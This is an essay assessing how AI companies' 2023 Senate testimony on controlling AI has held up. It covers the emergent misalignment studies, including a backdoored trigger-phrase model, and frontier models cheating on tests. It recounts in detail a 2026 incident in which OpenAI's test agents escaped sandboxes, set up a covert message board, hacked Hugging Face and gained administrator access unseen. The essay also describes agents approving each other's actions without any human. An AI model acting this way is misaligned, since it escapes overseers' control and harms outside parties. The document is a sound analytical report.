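# What AI companies told legislatures about controlling AI, and how those statements have aged

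## How to judge a statement about AI control made to a legislature

Since 2023, committees of the US Congress, the UK Parliament and the European Parliament have questioned companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) or supply the chips for it. Many company witnesses have made control claims, which are assurances that an AI system does only certain things, that its developers know how it will behave, that somebody can switch it off, or that a person makes the important decisions. Others have warned that nobody yet knows how to control AI reliably, and those warnings need checking too. All of these witnesses represent companies with a financial stake in the rules, and Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, has argued that the industry benefits if Congress thinks AI is too hard to understand.

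Comparing an old quotation with a recent headline proves little, because "control" has several meanings, AI systems have changed a great deal since 2023, and the quotation is usually a small part of what the witness told the committee.

### What testimony consists of

Testimony in the US Senate usually comes in four parts, described in *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by Congress's own research staff, the Congressional Research Service. The witness files a written statement at least one day before the hearing, and committees seldom limit its length. At the hearing, the witness gives a shortened spoken version. Senators then ask questions, and several committees limit each senator to five minutes at first. Afterwards, senators often send further questions, which the witness can answer in writing for the record.

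A company's statements can be spread across a hearing record. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of a hearing on 16 May 2023, the spoken statement of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, begins on page 6, his prepared statement on page 58, and his written answers to four senators on page 95. A company can also put its view on the record without being questioned. Stability AI had no witness at the hearing, but the same volume prints a letter from the company.

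According to the UK House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), anyone may send written evidence to a select committee in reply to a published call. In oral sessions, witnesses answer questions, usually without making an opening statement. A witness who can't answer a question may send the answer later in writing. Corrections go in a separate note, which the committee adds to the evidence as a footnote or a further document.

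European Parliament committees invite experts to hearings when they consider it essential to their work on a subject. The Parliament's *Hearings* page has the programmes and the speakers' contributions.

### Oaths, false statements and mistaken forecasts

Any US senator may administer an oath to a witness, but the Congressional Research Service notes that most committees rarely require one at hearings on legislation. Sworn testimony is more common at investigative and confirmation hearings. The Senate Judiciary Committee, unlike most, swears in its witnesses by custom, and it did so in May 2023. Commons committees can also take evidence on oath but rarely do. The European Parliament (2025) provides for oaths in its committees of inquiry, which investigate alleged breaches or maladministration of EU law. Witnesses may refuse to swear, but the committee formally notes the refusal.

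An unsworn witness in Washington is still under a legal duty. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) sets out two main offences:

- Section 1001 of the federal criminal code covers materially false statements, sworn or unsworn. Within Congress it reaches administrative matters and any investigation or review that a committee conducts under its authority. The prosecution must show that the speaker knew the statement was false, or chose not to know, and meant to deceive.
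- Perjury requires an oath, and also requires that the witness did not believe the statement. Confusion, mistake and faulty memory are not perjury.

Both offences depend on what the speaker believed at the time, so a forecast is not a false statement in law just because it turns out wrong. A witness who predicted one thing while privately expecting another would be in a different position, but someone would have to prove what the witness believed rather than that the forecast was wrong. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Campbell told the House of Lords on 4 June 1857 that it was "most preposterous" to swear a man to the truth on a speculative question. He moved that select committees should normally stop swearing their witnesses, but that committees on private bills should continue because they often had to settle contested facts.

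Today, a witness who knowingly misleads a House of Commons committee commits a contempt of the House, which the Committee of Privileges may investigate. Parliamentary privilege otherwise protects the witness, so nobody can base a civil or criminal case on evidence given formally to a committee.

American law also tolerates a good deal of evasion. In *Bronston v. United States*, a witness at a bankruptcy hearing was asked whether he had ever held a Swiss bank account. He had, but he replied only that his company once had one, which was true. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction and said the remedy for such answers was the "questioner's acuity". Judging an answer given to a legislator therefore requires knowing exactly what the legislator asked.

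### The systems in question

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The frontier models of 2023 are therefore well behind those of 2026.

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools as well as text replies. Early in 2026, an international group of experts reported that agents could already complete a variety of software tasks with limited human oversight, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

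The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can copy, run and alter the model. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper on such models, says flatly that once released, "they cannot be contained".

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tested abilities, failures and safeguards. It is often the best document to compare with testimony, because the same company wrote both.

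Most of the early testimony concerned chatbots. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing with a recording of an imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. ChatGPT produced text on request, and a person decided what to do with it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the best model on the tests of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached an estimated twelve hours.

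### Five kinds of control

Control claims fall into five kinds, and different evidence counts against each.

- Boundedness is the claim that a system can do only certain things, because of its training, its inputs or its connections to other software. A single action outside the stated range refutes it.
- Predictability is the claim that developers know beforehand how a system will behave. An unexpected ability counts against it even if no harm follows.
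- Containment means keeping a system inside the computing environment that its operator assigned to it.
- Ability to stop or recall covers two powers: halting a system while it runs, and withdrawing a model from everyone who has it.
- Human decision means that a person must approve an output before it takes effect. Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop.

A system can be controllable in some ways but not others. An open-weight model that only produces text and runs on a laptop with no internet connection is bounded and contained, but its developer cannot recall it. If a company runs an agent on its own servers and gives it access to a customer's email and bank account, the company can cut the agent off immediately, but the agent could do a very wide range of things first. If a clerk must approve each payment, a person still makes the decision, even when nobody foresaw what the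 agent would propose. But this safeguard does little if the clerk approves everything without reading it.

Recent incidents also show that containing an agent is separate from being able to stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of their environments during cybersecurity tests and hacked into other companies' systems, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*. Those were failures of containment. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) includes a table of incidents that records separately whether anyone could stop the agents. For the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the table shows no safe stop. For a test of Google's Gemini, it shows a crossed boundary and a run that stopped.

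How a model is used matters as much as which model it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying models used as chatbots. A company may therefore have tested a chatbot carefully, described it accurately to a committee, and still established rather little about the agent it later built on the same model.

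### From the exact words to a verdict

A fair assessment of a control claim goes through six steps:

1. Establish the exact wording from the official record, including the legislator's question and any fuller version in the written statement.
2. Identify the system and the period the witness meant. "Our current model" and "AI" are different subjects, and "does" promises less than "will".
3. List the conditions attached, both those the witness stated and those the claim plainly depended on.
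4. Gather the evidence available on the day of the testimony.
5. Gather the evidence since: incidents, newer capabilities and the company's own safety publications.
6. Give a verdict.

A claim can receive one of five verdicts. It has *held* if the evidence supports it for the systems, period and conditions the witness meant. It has *held in part* if the evidence supports one part of it but not another. It is *overtaken* if it was true of the systems of its day but is not true of today's. It is *contradicted* if the evidence shows it was false for the systems and period it covered. It is *untestable* if the wording is too vague to check, or if the evidence needed to check it does not exist or is not public.

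Whether a statement is overtaken or contradicted depends mostly on its tense. A witness who described the products of 2023 made no promise about 2026, but one who told a committee that AI would always stay within certain limits did. "Contradicted" means only that the claim turned out to be false. The witness may still have been honest and had good grounds for it, given the evidence available that day.

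As an invented example of these steps, suppose an executive told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, "Our model can only answer questions." Suppose also that the company ran the model on its own servers as a chatbot, connected it to no other software, and never published its parameters. In 2025, the company began selling agents built on its newer models.

The words "can only" mean that the model is unable to do anything else, which is a stronger claim than saying that the company forbids other uses. The present tense and the word "our" limit the claim to the company's own model in 2023. The claim also depended on an unstated condition, that nobody had connected the model to tools. Taken literally, it was already imprecise at the time, because chatbots also wrote speeches and computer code. The fair reading is that the model returned text and took no action of its own. On that reading, the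 claim was true in 2023 but the company's later agents made it out of date, so the verdict is "overtaken."

Small changes of wording would alter the result:

| Invented wording, May 2023 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model can only answer questions." | Overtaken | True of the 2023 chatbot, not of the company's agents |
| "Our models will only ever answer questions." | Contradicted | The promise covered later models, and those act through tools |
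| "Without access to tools, our model can only return text." | Held | The stated condition makes it true, though it gives little reassurance |
| "Our models will only ever answer questions, and we can shut down our service at any time." | Held in part | The first half failed; the company still controls its own servers |
| "Our model can only answer questions responsibly." | Untestable | The witness gave no standard for "responsibly" |

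### Hindsight and selection

Hindsight is the more obvious danger. An agent's escape from a test environment can make an earlier assurance look careless and an earlier warning wise, whatever grounds the witnesses had. Even specialists misjudge the pace of progress. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that by the end of the year the best model would manage software tasks of about 24 hours, up from five. Less than two months later, an estimate of twelve hours had convinced her that the forecast was much too conservative. Her error is easy to assess fairly because she had published a date, a number and a range of 15 to 40 hours. Witnesses before legislatures seldom give such details, so the second and fourth steps establish the period and the evidence available at the time before any later event is considered.

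The later evidence also has weaknesses. The twelve-hour estimate had a margin of error from about 5 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A verdict based on an incident that demonstrably happened is therefore usually firmer than one based on a test score.

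Choosing which statements to examine introduces bias before any of them is judged. A short, confident sentence is repeated more often than the qualification fifty pages later in the same volume, and an assurance that failed attracts more notice than one that held. The remedy is to read all of the testimony, use the fullest version of each claim, and include successful assurances and mistaken warnings. Some bias remains because the record contains only those who speak. For example, Altman declined an invitation to appear at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, cited in Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Prominent statements by willing witnesses are not a random sample, so counting how many proved right cannot show how often AI companies in general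 are right.

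## Nvidia in September 2023: AI "can do only what we train it to do"

On 12 September 2023, Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality." Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, though Dally didn't define it. He was under oath and was talking about AI in general, not one company's product. His supporting argument included the words "always" and "never", which makes it one of the most categorical claims a company witness has made about controlling AI, and one of the easier to test.

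Nvidia designs the processors on which many other companies train and run AI models. In *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, Dally (2023) said that over 40,000 companies used its platforms. He supported licensing for AI services in high-risk fields such as medicine and banking, and said that less dangerous uses might need lighter rules. His account of how AI works suits both that policy and Nvidia's interests as a chip supplier, because if an AI can do harm only through the things people connect it to, regulators can focus on how customers use AI and worry less about the chips and models themselves.

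### The argument

In his written statement, Dally reasoned as follows:

- Developers choose the tasks they want an AI to perform and train it for those tasks. It "can do only what we train it to do."
- It is also limited by "the inputs provided to it, and the nature of its output."
- It "resides exactly where we put it."
- It "can only affect what its outputs are connected to."
- Humans "will always decide how much decision-making power to cede to AI models", and the models "will never seize power by themselves."
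- "We can keep a human in the loop for any activity we wish."

His example was an AI trained to answer questions. Nobody has trained it to drive cars, fly aircraft or run the power grid, and nobody has connected it to those systems. Even if it could explain how to do those things, it would have no way to take over a car or a plane.

Dally's points about training, inputs and connections are claims that AI is bounded. His point about where an AI resides is a claim that it is contained, and the last two are about human decisions. He did not limit any of these claims to Nvidia's products or to the systems of 2023, so evidence from 2026 counts against them even when it concerns later systems.

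In his spoken testimony, which was shorter than his written statement, Dally told the senators that AI is limited by its training, inputs and output, that humans will always decide how much power to give it, and that uncontrollable AGI is science fiction (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Only the written statement contains the phrase "can do only what we train it to do" and two important concessions.

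### What Dally conceded in writing

Dally defined frontier models more narrowly than most people do, as next-generation systems far beyond anything then available. He excluded ChatGPT and its existing competitors, saying developers and millions of users had already explored them thoroughly. He said frontier models "may possess unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities," so developers should not release them until they were safe and did exactly what people wanted.

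He also accepted that developers may be unable to "predict everything that a given AI model will do," but added that the way people build and connect a model limits what it can do.

After these concessions, Dally was no longer claiming that developers can always predict a model's behaviour. He had also weakened his point about training, because a model with an ability that surprises its developers can do something they did not set out to teach it. He was left with his point about connections, that an unexpected ability does no harm if nobody has linked the model to anything it could damage, or if a person checks its output first.

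A later passage of the statement is in tension with the claim that AI "resides exactly where we put it." Arguing for international cooperation, Dally told the committee that AI software could travel anywhere in the world "at the press of a button" and that no company controlled a chokepoint. So the "we" who decide where an AI resides includes anyone able to copy it, even if they are careless.

### Senator Blumenthal's challenge

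Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, immediately questioned Dally's description of AI beyond human control as science fiction. He said that "science fiction has a way of coming true" and asked how to stop that from happening.

Blumenthal had also attributed to Dally the view that autonomous AI was science fiction. Dally replied that Nvidia worked with autonomous vehicles all the time, and that he had been describing AI that gets out of control as science fiction. He then gave his fullest account of the human-in-the-loop argument. An AI, he said, is a program that takes an input and produces an output, and it cannot do harm if people connect nothing dangerous to the output. Where grievous harm is possible, people should make sure that a person stands between the model's output and any damage it could do. He thought AI would not shut down the power grid or bring down aircraft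 as long as people took care to do this in "the critical loops".

The spoken answer was more careful than the written claim, "We can keep a human in the loop for any activity we wish," which has no conditions. The spoken answer covers only critical applications and depends on people being careful. It also holds only if someone can tell in advance which applications are critical. Practice can depart far from this rule even in Dally's own example, because a fully self-driving car steers and brakes without a person approving each output, and those outputs can kill people.

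Blumenthal had more questions but kept to a five-minute round, which left any follow-up on the point to his colleagues. Brad Smith of Microsoft, testifying beside Dally, asked for emergency brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure. Senator Josh Hawley later sent Dally three written questions. Dally's answers, in *Questions for the Record*, cover Taiwan, semiconductor supply and American leadership in AI, but not control.

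### Can an AI do only what people train it to do?

Some evidence against the training premise already existed when Nvidia made this claim. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from about a decade earlier, in which an AI learning to play a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the course. Engineers call this reward hacking, because the developers wanted the AI to race but had rewarded something slightly different.

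The most striking evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, an early 2025 paper in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They used about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with a security flaw and no warning about it. None of the examples concerned politics, ethics or how AI should treat people.

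The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to human interests or contrary to what its developers intended. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced many kinds, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

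The team trained comparison models, which helped narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code remained well behaved, as did one trained on flawed code that users had requested for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misbehavior, and it seems to have mattered whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving its user or helping with a legitimate request. The team also trained a version that misbehaved only when the question contained a particular trigger phrase, so anyone testing it without the phrase would have thought it safe.

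OpenAI's own researchers followed this up within months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues found the same effect after training models to give wrong advice in fields such as health and car maintenance, and also after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of example answers. To look for a cause, they compared a model's internal activity before and after the harmful training, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into recognisable features. Several features corresponded to what they called misaligned personas, roughly the manner of a bad character. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the result as showing that activity in such features both predicts and controls the misbehaviour. OpenAI's team also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in the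 models they tested.

Work published in 2026 has helped explain the effect, but it remains a problem for Dally's premise. *Follow the Gradient* describes an explanation by Soligo and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad behaviour end up with a similar internal representation of general misalignment. They argue that the broad trait is more stable than the narrow one and fits the training data better. If that is right, a developer who trains a model to misbehave in one narrow way should expect the misbehaviour to spread, and keeping it narrow would take extra work. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. They used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict its scores on particular questions afterwards, which gives some hope that developers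 will learn to foresee these effects.

Nobody has settled why it happens. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) expresses doubt that explanations based on a model's internal activity will generalise, and notes that the original researchers found the effect by accident. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) reports that known remedies reduce the effect without eliminating it, and that some only hide it, so that a model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves in particular contexts. It also gives reasons for caution about figures such as the 20 percent. The measured rate changes substantially when researchers score identical answers with a different judge or threshold, and the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

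Dally wrote that "we first decide what tasks we want our AI to perform" and then train it for those tasks. Betley's team decided that GPT-4o should write insecure code, and they got a model that also advocated slavery. A defender of Dally could reply that GPT-4o could always write villainous text if asked, because it had learned to from human writing in its original training. On this view, fine-tuning changed what the model tended to do, but it still did only what people had trained it to do. That is a weaker claim than Dally meant, and it would be useless to a senator, because no behaviour could refute it if "what we train it to do" covers everything a model absorbs from its data.

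Models that researchers have not deliberately spoiled also behave in ways their developers did not intend. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in July that at least one in six successes by frontier models on the hardest tasks set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, involved cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested cheated or tried to.

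### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Dally's other premises concern where an AI is, what it can reach and who decides what it may do. An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 tested them all.

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, was responsible for most of what followed. The company ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that restrict what code a model can run and what it can affect outside. It had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the environments where it trained the research model, and the agents on this test were supposed to work separately. But they could install software packages through an internal service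 that had internet access for a limited purpose. OpenAI also ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do.

The agents set up a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into outside services, chiefly Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. They also broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

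METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, according to Liu. Roughly 1,200 of them, or about one in eight, joined the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those, more than half, took part in compromising Hugging Face.

Most of this effort went toward passing a test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. According to METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Platformer, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the test was scored. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's scoring program did not run the check they anticipated.

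Some agents read the board, described the activity as clearly unethical and left. Others objected to particular tactics, and one rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. These refusals did not stop the group.

OpenAI's staff were slow to understand what was happening. The dates below come from OpenAI's account, except for the June alert, which Axios found in the company's longer technical report.

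| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents | Did not notice |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw this and the message board, but those who led the response in July did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop |
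| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use crashed the shared software service | Opened a security incident, repaired the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents rebuilt the message board and regained internet access | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion | Had not yet connected it with their own agents |
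| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and a security alert went off | Began stopping the test runs, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert that OpenAI finally acted on came 68 days after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem in early July, but it had cleared the board without understanding what the board was for. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank IAPS, credits Hugging Face with detecting, containing and stopping the attack on its own systems.

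OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' chains of thought, the running text in which a model works through a problem, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes outside experts who said that basic precautions were also missing, such as closer monitoring and test machines with no outside network connection. The article also describes separate incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Three years after questioning Dally, Senator Blumenthal told OpenAI in a letter that new research pointed to a broader operation than the company had acknowledged (Senator Blumenthal's office, September 2026).

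OpenAI's explanation concerns training as well as containment. The company had trained some agents to work together, with permission, using tools built for the purpose, and it believes its agents' unauthorised communication grew out of that training. It also found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that were off limits and were sometimes rewarded for it. Training therefore shaped what the agents did in July, though OpenAI never set that behaviour as a task.

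### The best defence of Dally

The incident gives Dally's defenders some good evidence. The agents reached Hugging Face only through connections that people had built and left open. OpenAI had linked the sandboxes to the software service and given the service access to the internet. Hugging Face's systems had flaws, and some of its users' credentials were publicly exposed. Without those openings, the agents could not have acted outside their sandboxes, whatever they wrote to one another.

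People had also made the other choices that mattered. OpenAI gave capable models a hacking task, reduced their safeguards and did not turn on a monitor to read their reasoning. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

Finally, people shut the agents down without having to overcome any resistance from them. Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its systems, and OpenAI stopped the test runs once it recognised the problem. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. An AI that people can turn off when they decide to is not uncontrollable in the sense that Dally's opponents feared.

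Much of this is right, and the point about connections is right almost by definition, because software cannot affect a machine it cannot reach. But "connected" has come to mean more than it does in Dally's example, where an engineer deliberately installs the link between a computer and a car's brakes. An engineer can list such connections and decide whether each one is safe. The agents of 2026 got through flaws nobody had known about, in a sandbox that OpenAI says it had tested and validated. To apply Dally's rule, OpenAI would have needed a list of everything its agents could reach, including routes that only the agents had discovered.

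The claim is still true, but it is no longer reassuring, because a model that can find new flaws in a system can use connections that engineers never intended. In 2023, few models could find a new flaw in a well-built system, so the intended connections were a fair guide to the ones a model could use. By September 2026, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

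The shutdown deserves some credit, but it came late, and being able to stop a system is of limited use to people who don't know they need to. The table of incidents mentioned in the previous section records no safe stop for the agents that entered Hugging Face. That is fair, because people ended the runs only after the agents had entered the company's servers and copied private data.

### The human in the loop, three years on

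Dally told Blumenthal that people should put a human in the loop wherever an AI's output could cause grievous harm. Applied strictly, that rule would probably not have put anyone in charge of the agents in ExploitGym, because they were taking an internal test on isolated machines and their outputs were supposed to stay there. Unlike a power station, a sandboxed test isn't obviously a critical loop until the agents get out.

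Platformer reports that METR's search of the records found only three to six cases in which agents briefly considered alerting humans to the hacking. OpenAI describes one agent that doubted whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued, though no human had taken part in the approval.

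Having a person able to intervene was not enough either. On 27 June a security alert reached OpenAI's on-call staff, who had the authority to stop the evaluation. They looked into the alert and let the evaluation run, evidently without understanding what they were seeing.

IAPS quotes a description of the attack on Hugging Face as tens of thousands of automated actions over about three days, far too many for one person to examine individually. OpenAI appears to have concluded that a person is sometimes too slow to be the final safeguard. It has since told its staff that, for the most severe alerts, they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. People would still set the rules for such a system, but software would make the immediate decision to stop.

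Human approval can still work when the model can't bypass it and the person pays attention. The Inquirer describes a test in which an Anthropic model created online profiles and used them to pressure a software developer to accept malicious code. The developer did not approve it, which ended that attempt. Dally had this kind of check in mind, and it worked because the model had no other way to get its code into the project.

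### Verdicts

Each of Dally's premises fares differently.

| Dally's claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI can do only what people train it to do | Contradicted | Narrow training has produced broad misbehaviour, and OpenAI's agents extended permitted teamwork into unauthorised communication |
| Its inputs and the nature of its output limit it | Overtaken | This was a fair description of a chatbot, but agents find their own inputs and their outputs include commands that other software carries out |
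| It resides exactly where people put it | Held in part | OpenAI does not describe its model copying itself elsewhere, but the agents ran code on other companies' machines |
| It can affect only what its outputs are connected to | Held | No software can act without a connection, though people may not know which connections exist |
| Humans will always decide how much power it has | Contradicted | Agents gained administrator access that nobody had granted them |
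| A human can stay in the loop for any activity people choose | Held in part | This works at checkpoints that people have set up and understand, and fails for activity they don't know about |
| Uncontrollable AGI is science fiction, not reality | Held for 2023, untestable as a forecast | No such system existed, and Dally gave no definition or date by which to judge later ones |

A defender would most dispute the verdict on power. Dally wrote that AI models "will have only the power we give them", but the agents gained administrator access to parts of both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, which is a form of power in any ordinary sense. He said "always" and "never", so a single clear exception is enough to contradict him. In his defense, people took the access back, and he may have been thinking of armies and governments, neither of which an AI has seized control of.

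Dally's remark about science fiction was correct for the AI of 2023, and even the agents of 2026 stopped when people stopped them. But he also gave the senators reasons to believe that AI could not escape human control, and the strongest was that engineers know what they have connected. After July 2026, OpenAI could not say that about its own test machines. The company now writes that its models are reaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control."

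## OpenAI and IBM in May 2023: "a tool, not a creature"

Four months before Dally testified, the same Senate subcommittee heard two shorter assurances about control. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told it to think of GPT-4, then his company's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature." He added that people have "a great deal of control" over it in how they use it. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, said, "These systems are within our control today, as are the solutions."

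Both witnesses spoke in the present tense. Altman named one model and Montgomery said "today", so neither made Dally's mistake of promising what AI will always or never do. Altman also said that before OpenAI releases "any new system", it "conducts extensive testing, engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record. That claim can be checked against three years of releases.

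### An answer about jobs

Altman made his remark about a tool while answering a question about employment. Senator Richard Blumenthal had read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, said job losses were his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman replied that GPT-4 would help people with parts of their work and would automate some jobs entirely. In that context, "control" meant that a worker decides what to ask GPT-4 for and what to do with the result. Altman was not discussing whether OpenAI could foresee the model's behaviour or withdraw it.

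Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who was testifying beside Altman, told Blumenthal that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. Answering again, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) gives a fuller version of the argument. It describes current models as large statistical prediction machines, similar to a phone's auto-complete but far bigger, that are "still human-directed" because they try to follow users' instructions. Altman said this was a large part of why OpenAI could not anticipate every use, abuse or failure. Users' control therefore makes the model less predictable for its developer, since millions of people can direct it to do things OpenAI never considered. The word "still"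 also leaves open the possibility that people will later direct the systems less.

Marcus described an early sign of that time. Soon after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI released plugins that connected ChatGPT to other services. Within weeks, outside developers had built Auto-GPT, free software that gave a model direct internet access and let it write source code. Marcus said it frightened him. Auto-GPT worked badly in 2023, and a person still had to start it, but it showed that GPT-4 would not remain limited to returning text to a reader.

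The verdict on "tool" is *overtaken*. As a chatbot, GPT-4 left its users a great deal of control. By September 2026, OpenAI (2026) was describing a product called dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything", and its research agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer. A customer still chooses whether to use an agent and what to ask of it, but sees and approves far fewer of the steps. Altman's claim that AI is "not a creature" cannot be tested, because he did not say what would count as one.

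### IBM's "within our control today"

Montgomery's sentence came from her opening statement, where she argued that Congress did not have to "slam the brakes on innovation". IBM wanted what it called precision regulation, with rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. That policy is easier to defend if the technology is already under control. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the United States needed a new agency for AI, she said, "I don't think so", according to Justin Hendrix's transcript of the hearing (2023). She later agreed with Senator Cory Booker, however, that she could imagine the need for one.

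Her claim is ambiguous because "our" could mean IBM, the industry or society. "These systems" evidently meant generative AI in general, since that was the subject of her statement. IBM sold AI to businesses and had no consumer chatbot, so she was largely vouching for other companies' products.

Marcus spoke next and said nearly the opposite. He said the industry had built machines "like bulls in a china shop: powerful, reckless, and difficult to control," and that even their makers did not entirely understand how they worked. He gave the example of a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Later he brought up Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which had recommended that a journalist get divorced. Marcus said that he would have temporarily withdrawn Sydney and that Microsoft did not.

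The two witnesses meant different things by control. Marcus meant predictability, and his examples show that developers in 2023 could not reliably foresee what their chatbots would write. Montgomery meant the power of companies and Congress to decide how people use AI. Sydney fits both accounts because it surprised the public but ran on Microsoft's servers, so the company could have switched it off.

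Her claim *held in part*. Companies that ran models on their own servers could stop them, and no 2023 system is known to have resisted being stopped. But the companies could not predict their models' behaviour well, and nobody could recall an open-weight model once it had been released. She limited her claim to "today", so evidence from 2026 does not count against it.

Marcus's warning has aged better than his timeline. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that artificial general intelligence was 50 years away, but OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

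### Altman's warnings and his call for licences

The rest of Altman's testimony is his best defence. He told Senator Josh Hawley that one of his greatest concerns was models' ability to manipulate and persuade people, including through disinformation tailored to one person in conversation. When asked about a six-month pause in developing models beyond GPT-4, he rejected a pause of fixed length. He expected that OpenAI would at some point find something it did not understand and have to stop, but said "we don't see that yet."

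Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed these:

1. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
2. A set of safety standards would include specific tests for dangerous capabilities that a model must pass before release.
3. Independent experts would audit whether a model met those standards, so that the public would not depend on the company or the agency alone.

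When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on where to draw the line, Altman said that computing power used in training would be the easiest threshold, but that he preferred one based on capabilities. His examples were the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licences were for more powerful future systems and were unnecessary for the capabilities models had at the time.

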